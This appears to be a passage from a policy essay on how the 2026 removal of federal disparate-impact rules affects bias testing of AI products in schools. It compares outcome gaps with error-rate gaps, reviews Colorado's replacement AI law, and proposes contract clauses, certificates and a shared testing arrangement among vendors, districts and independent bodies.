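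Suppose parents discover that the reading product misses far more struggling readers in group B. Before July, they could have complained to the department, and the district might have had to justify using the product. Now they need evidence that somebody meant to disadvantage their children. A model has no intentions in the legal sense, so the evidence has to concern the people who chose or kept it. Proof that the district knew about the gap may not be enough, because in 1979 the Supreme Court defined discriminatory purpose as acting "because of" a harmful effect, not merely "in spite of" it.

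It is hard to know how much protection students have lost. The Department of Justice (2025) removed similar provisions from its own rules in December 2025 and described its enforcement of them since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic". But rules can influence schools without much enforcement. In *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026), Ray Li of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund argues that districts wrote their policies with disparate impact in mind because they might have to justify them.

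The new rule covers only Title VI, so the separate federal rules on sex and disability still apply. Schools must still keep compliance data and give them to the department on request. Nixon Peabody lists California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island among the states whose own laws may still prohibit unintended harm. The firm also expects a court challenge, partly because the department skipped the usual period for public comment.

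In December the department also withdrew 118 guidance documents. It called them "outdated, inconsistent, or unnecessary" and wanted to curb federal micromanagement (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*). One of them, from November 2024, addressed AI bias in schools (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*). The withdrawal changed no one's legal duties, because guidance does not have the force of law, but it removed the document a district could have shown a vendor to explain why it was asking about bias.

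### The case for each side

The government's argument is about what the old rules pushed schools to do. The U.S. Department of Education objects that demographic data alone could establish a violation, even if a school applied the same rule to everyone. The Department of Justice gives the fullest version:

1. A school risks liability for unequal outcomes that it may not even know about.
2. To protect itself, it has to analyse its outcomes by race.
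3. If it finds a gap, the safest response is to make the numbers match, which means treating individual students differently because of their race.
4. The Constitution forbids exactly that, except under the strictest conditions.

The Department of Justice also considers the usual racial categories arbitrary and argues that schools were confused by rules that seemed to both forbid and require the same conduct. Kimberly Richey, the Education Department's civil rights chief, made the moral argument that "a child is so much more than a number in a data set."

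Civil rights groups focus on the effect on excluded students. In ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law says that an unjust and unnecessary barrier has essentially the same effect as explicit exclusion. Catherine Lhamon, who ran the department's civil rights office under Presidents Obama and Biden, points out that intent is harder to prove. If nobody meant any harm, there may be no incriminating email or remark to find, and comparing groups is the only way to notice the harm. Kristin Woelfel of CDT warned in a statement quoted by K-12 Dive that the rule change comes as more research shows the use of AI in schools "unintentionally harming students".

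The government overstates what the old test did. An unequal outcome only started an investigation, and the school could then justify its policy. Lhamon says the office sometimes found no unjustified effect. The government's better argument is that the test put pressure on schools. A small district that cannot afford an investigation may change its numbers to avoid one, even if it would have won.

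It is also unclear how far the government's objection goes. *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* (Ma, 2026) describes the administration as treating the examination of group outcomes as racial discrimination in itself. The Department of Justice takes a narrower position in its rule. It allows data on unequal outcomes as evidence of intentional discrimination, which it considers "materially" different from making a school liable for the outcomes themselves. It also keeps a provision that organisations receiving federal funds should have racial and ethnic data available, which would be hard to reconcile with a ban on examining group outcomes.

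### Are error rates outcomes?

The dispute has mostly been about differences in outcomes such as suspensions. A bias test usually compares errors across groups, and the reading product shows that this is a different comparison.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: share of all students flagged | 24 percent | 38 percent | 14 points |
| Error: share flagged among students who do not need help | 10 percent | 10 percent | None |
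| Error: share missed among students who need help | 20 percent | 20 percent | None |

A reviewer who compared outcomes would ask the district to explain a 14-point gap, while one who compared errors would find that the product treats children with the same reading needs alike. If the product instead flagged the groups at equal rates, their outcomes would match, but it would miss more of the struggling readers in group B.

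This difference answers one of the main objections to disparate-impact statistics, that gaps can have causes other than discrimination. An interviewee in Education Week (2026) mentions poverty and family dynamics as possible causes of gaps in school discipline. Such causes may well explain why more children in group B need help, but they do not justify a product that misses a larger share of the children in that group who need it. The answer is weaker if the reference labels are biased.

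Whether the objection about racial balancing applies depends on what happens after the test. Measuring error rates does not change how any student is treated. If the vendor then closes the gap by giving each racial group its own threshold, two children with the same score can get different treatment because of their race. The government objects to this, and a court might well forbid it. But many repairs apply to all students. A vendor can fix a bug, restore an old prompt, collect more varied training data or refuse to judge very short texts. A district that wants to avoid the legal risk should ask for these repairs first.

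Both comparisons require the tester to sort students by race, so anyone who objects to that on principle will reject a test of error rates too. Testing by disability or level of English avoids this objection but will miss some racial gaps.

The two acts are different, although they begin in the same way. The difference is of little help to a vendor or a family dealing with the Education Department, because a gap in error rates is still an unintended effect and the department will no longer act on it. But the new rules do not prohibit districts from measuring such gaps. Some districts may avoid doing so anyway, since Ma reports that the administration has threatened to punish schools for any consideration of race in their policies. That would be a mistake even for a district concerned only with defending itself against discrimination claims. Nixon Peabody advises universities that data showing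 consistent treatment may be their best evidence that they did not discriminate on purpose.

### Colorado's new law

States can require more than the federal government does. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have obliged companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas including education, with a risk management programme and annual impact assessments, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The state postponed the act, Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop it, and the legislature replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions from January 1, 2027.

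The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, does not require bias testing. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about access to education, jobs, housing and some other services. Vendors must tell the organisations that use their products about the intended uses, the kinds of training data and any known limitations, and must give them instructions for monitoring and human review. If a decision goes against a student, the school has 30 days to explain the technology's role. The student's family can ask for inaccurate data to be corrected and, where commercially reasonable, for a person to reconsider the decision.

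Many school products will fall outside even these rules, because the law excludes "classroom personalization" and routine student support as long as they do not materially influence access to an opportunity. An essay scorer that decides who enters an advanced class is probably covered, while the same scorer used for weekly homework probably is not. The reading product could go either way, depending on whether extra lessons count as an educational opportunity. Even if they do, the family of a child it wrongly passes over may not know there was a decision to contest, so a right to human review gives them little protection.

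The duty to disclose "known" limitations is flawed because a vendor that never compares groups will never know of a gap, and so has nothing to disclose. The liability rules give vendors a little more reason to test. If somebody sues under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, the court divides liability between vendor and school according to fault, and the law voids contract terms that shift the cost of one party's own discrimination onto the other. A vendor therefore cannot make a district pay for the vendor's discrimination, though it might still decide that not testing is cheaper.

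The law's most useful provision for repeated testing requires vendors to tell schools about any change to the software, model parameters or default settings that is likely to affect performance materially. A new underlying model would normally qualify, and a lower default threshold might too. However, the deadline is only "a reasonable time", so the notice could arrive after students have started using the new version.

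Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, generally after giving the company 60 days to fix a violation. Draft rules from August would extend some obligations to "midstream developers", according to Byte Back (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, argued at the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let organisations that use the technology keep avoiding responsibility. Holding more organisations responsible would not help much with bias unless somebody tests for it.

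### What a contract can require

A district can require testing without a new law by making it a condition of purchase. The terms need to be specific because vendors can easily meet vague ones.

| Clause | What the district should get | Loophole to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Results by group | Error rates and student numbers for each group every year, on a measure and margin agreed in advance | An overall accuracy figure, or a measure the vendor picks afterwards |
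| Notice of changes | Warning before the model, prompt or threshold changes, with new test results | Release notes that appear after the change |
| Access to outputs | A score for every student, including those the product did not flag | A dashboard that shows only flagged students |
| Audit rights | Permission for the district, or a tester it names, to run its own test set and publish the results | Terms of use that forbid testing or publication |
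| Remedy | A deadline for fixing a confirmed gap, and the right to leave without penalty | A promise to "work to reduce bias" |

The notice period has to be realistic, because a vendor cannot promise a district six months' notice if its own supplier retires models with only three. Such a vendor can instead commit to rerunning the tests before it switches students to a new model, and to keeping a tested alternative ready.

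Audit rights may be the hardest clause to get. Vendors have fair reasons to limit them, since testers could leak the product's prompts or overload its servers. A confidentiality agreement and a cap on the number of requests would address both concerns, but the vendor should not be able to keep the error rates secret.

A large district can insist on these terms, but a small one often has to accept the vendor's standard contract. For student privacy, many American districts use a shared agreement, drafted through the Student Data Privacy Consortium, that lets a vendor offer the terms it has agreed with one district to others in the state. Small districts could get bias clauses in the same way.

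### Certificates and product standards

In September 2026, Shauna Knox argued in an opinion piece for The Hechinger Report that districts should require a bias test before signing any contract. This is the right time to require one, because a district has the most bargaining power before it signs and before teachers depend on the product. But that test alone, like any test before release, would miss any changes the vendor makes to the model during the contract. A district could also make a new test a condition of each renewal.

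Certificates save a district from judging each product itself. Digital Promise, an American education non-profit, certifies products for responsible AI design and created an earlier certificate for racial equity in AI design. Reviewers assess evidence that the vendor submits. This can show that a company has a sensible process for finding bias, but the product may still perform much better for some groups of students than for others. Before relying on a certificate, a district should find out which version of the product it covers and whether anyone measured error rates by group.

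In its safety standards for generative AI products in schools, the UK Department for Education asks developers to test with a diverse and realistic range of users and to test new versions before release. Testing new versions suits products that change often better than a one-off certificate does. But the standards set no maximum gap between groups, and a vendor could meet the request for diverse users by including a few English learners in a trial too small to compare them with other students.

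A better certificate would name the version, the groups, the number of students and the margin, and would expire when the underlying model changed. Vendors would dislike the last condition, since a product might need a new certificate every year. The certifier could make this easier for them by accepting a rerun of the fixed test set and asking for a full review only if the results changed.

### Vendors, districts or independent testers

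No single organisation is well placed to do all of the testing.

| Tester | Access | Incentive | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Sees every version and output, but usually lacks students' group records | May lose sales if it reports a gap | Low per district, because one test serves many customers |
| District | Has group records and later results, but cannot see the model or planned changes | Answers to families, but may not want to admit buying a faulty product | High for a small district, which may have no one able to do it |
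| Independent body | Has only what vendors and districts provide | Most willing to publish bad results, unless the vendor chooses and pays it | High to set up, but low per district if many share it |

The vendor has to run the frequent tests, because only the vendor knows when it is about to change a prompt. But leaving all the testing to the vendor would be unwise, because it would choose the measure, the groups and the test set for a result that affects its own income, and nobody could tell whether the test was honest. The EU relies on vendors to test their own education products, although national authorities can demand to see the vendors' documents.

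Districts can correct for some of this by setting the margin and joining the vendor's outputs to their own records, but few have enough students to do the statistics alone. Showing that false positive rates are equal to within 3 points takes about 1,700 students per group who should not be flagged, and the small district in the earlier example has 60 such students in group B. It would need to combine its data with those of about 28 other districts of the same size. The districts could also share the work. The 67 hours of monthly reading assessments would be a heavy burden for one small district, but split among 29 they come to between two and three hours each.

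Independent bodies are well placed to organise such a pool, but they can do little without access to data. Common Sense Media could test behaviour plans from the outside because anyone can type in a name, but without that access it could not have measured how often a reading product misses struggling English learners. The auditors of the Dutch student finance algorithm got much further because they had official records and group figures.

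The most workable way to divide the testing is for each party to do the part it can do best. The vendor tests every new version and reports the results. Districts calculate error rates by group inside their own systems. An independent body, perhaps at a state university, pools the counts, keeps a private test set and repeats a sample of the vendor's tests. The state should choose and pay that body, possibly from a small charge on each contract, since a tester that depends on vendors for business has a reason to be lenient.

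When several parties share the testing, each may assume another has done it. The contract should therefore make the vendor responsible for ensuring that every test is done, including those others carry out, and suspend payments to the vendor if a result is overdue. If the result is late because the district has not matched the records, the vendor should still be paid, and the district should have to tell families that nobody has checked the product that year.
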